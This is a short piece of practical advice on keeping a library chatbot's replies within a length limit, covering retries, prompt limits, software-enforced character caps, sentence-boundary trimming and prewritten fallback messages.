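The right choice depends on what happens when a reply is too long. If the library chose 50 words because readers like short answers, a complete 56-word reply is better than one missing its last sentence, so the software shouldn't trim it. The library can prefill the reply, lower the temperature, and retry only when a reply goes well over the limit, such as past 80 words. Fine-tuning is worth considering if many replies are still too long, or if the tone is also wrong and the library expects to keep the same model for a long time.

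If an overrun breaks the product, as with a text message or a screen that can't scroll, the order changes:

1. Make the software enforce the limit in the unit that matters, such as characters, before anything reaches the reader.
2. Set a lower limit in the prompt, so that small overruns still fit.
3. If a reply is too long, try once more. Use a revision if the model is good at revising and a fresh attempt if it isn't.
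4. If the second attempt is also too long, trim it at the end of a sentence.
5. If no complete sentence fits, or trimming could remove a warning, send a prewritten message such as "That answer is too long for a text. Please ask at the desk."
6. If many replies reach steps 4 and 5, try a different model, then length training or steering. Keep the software check even if the new version passes every test.

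Text that has to fill an exact space is a separate case, for which CAPEL's countdown markers may work better than repeated retries.
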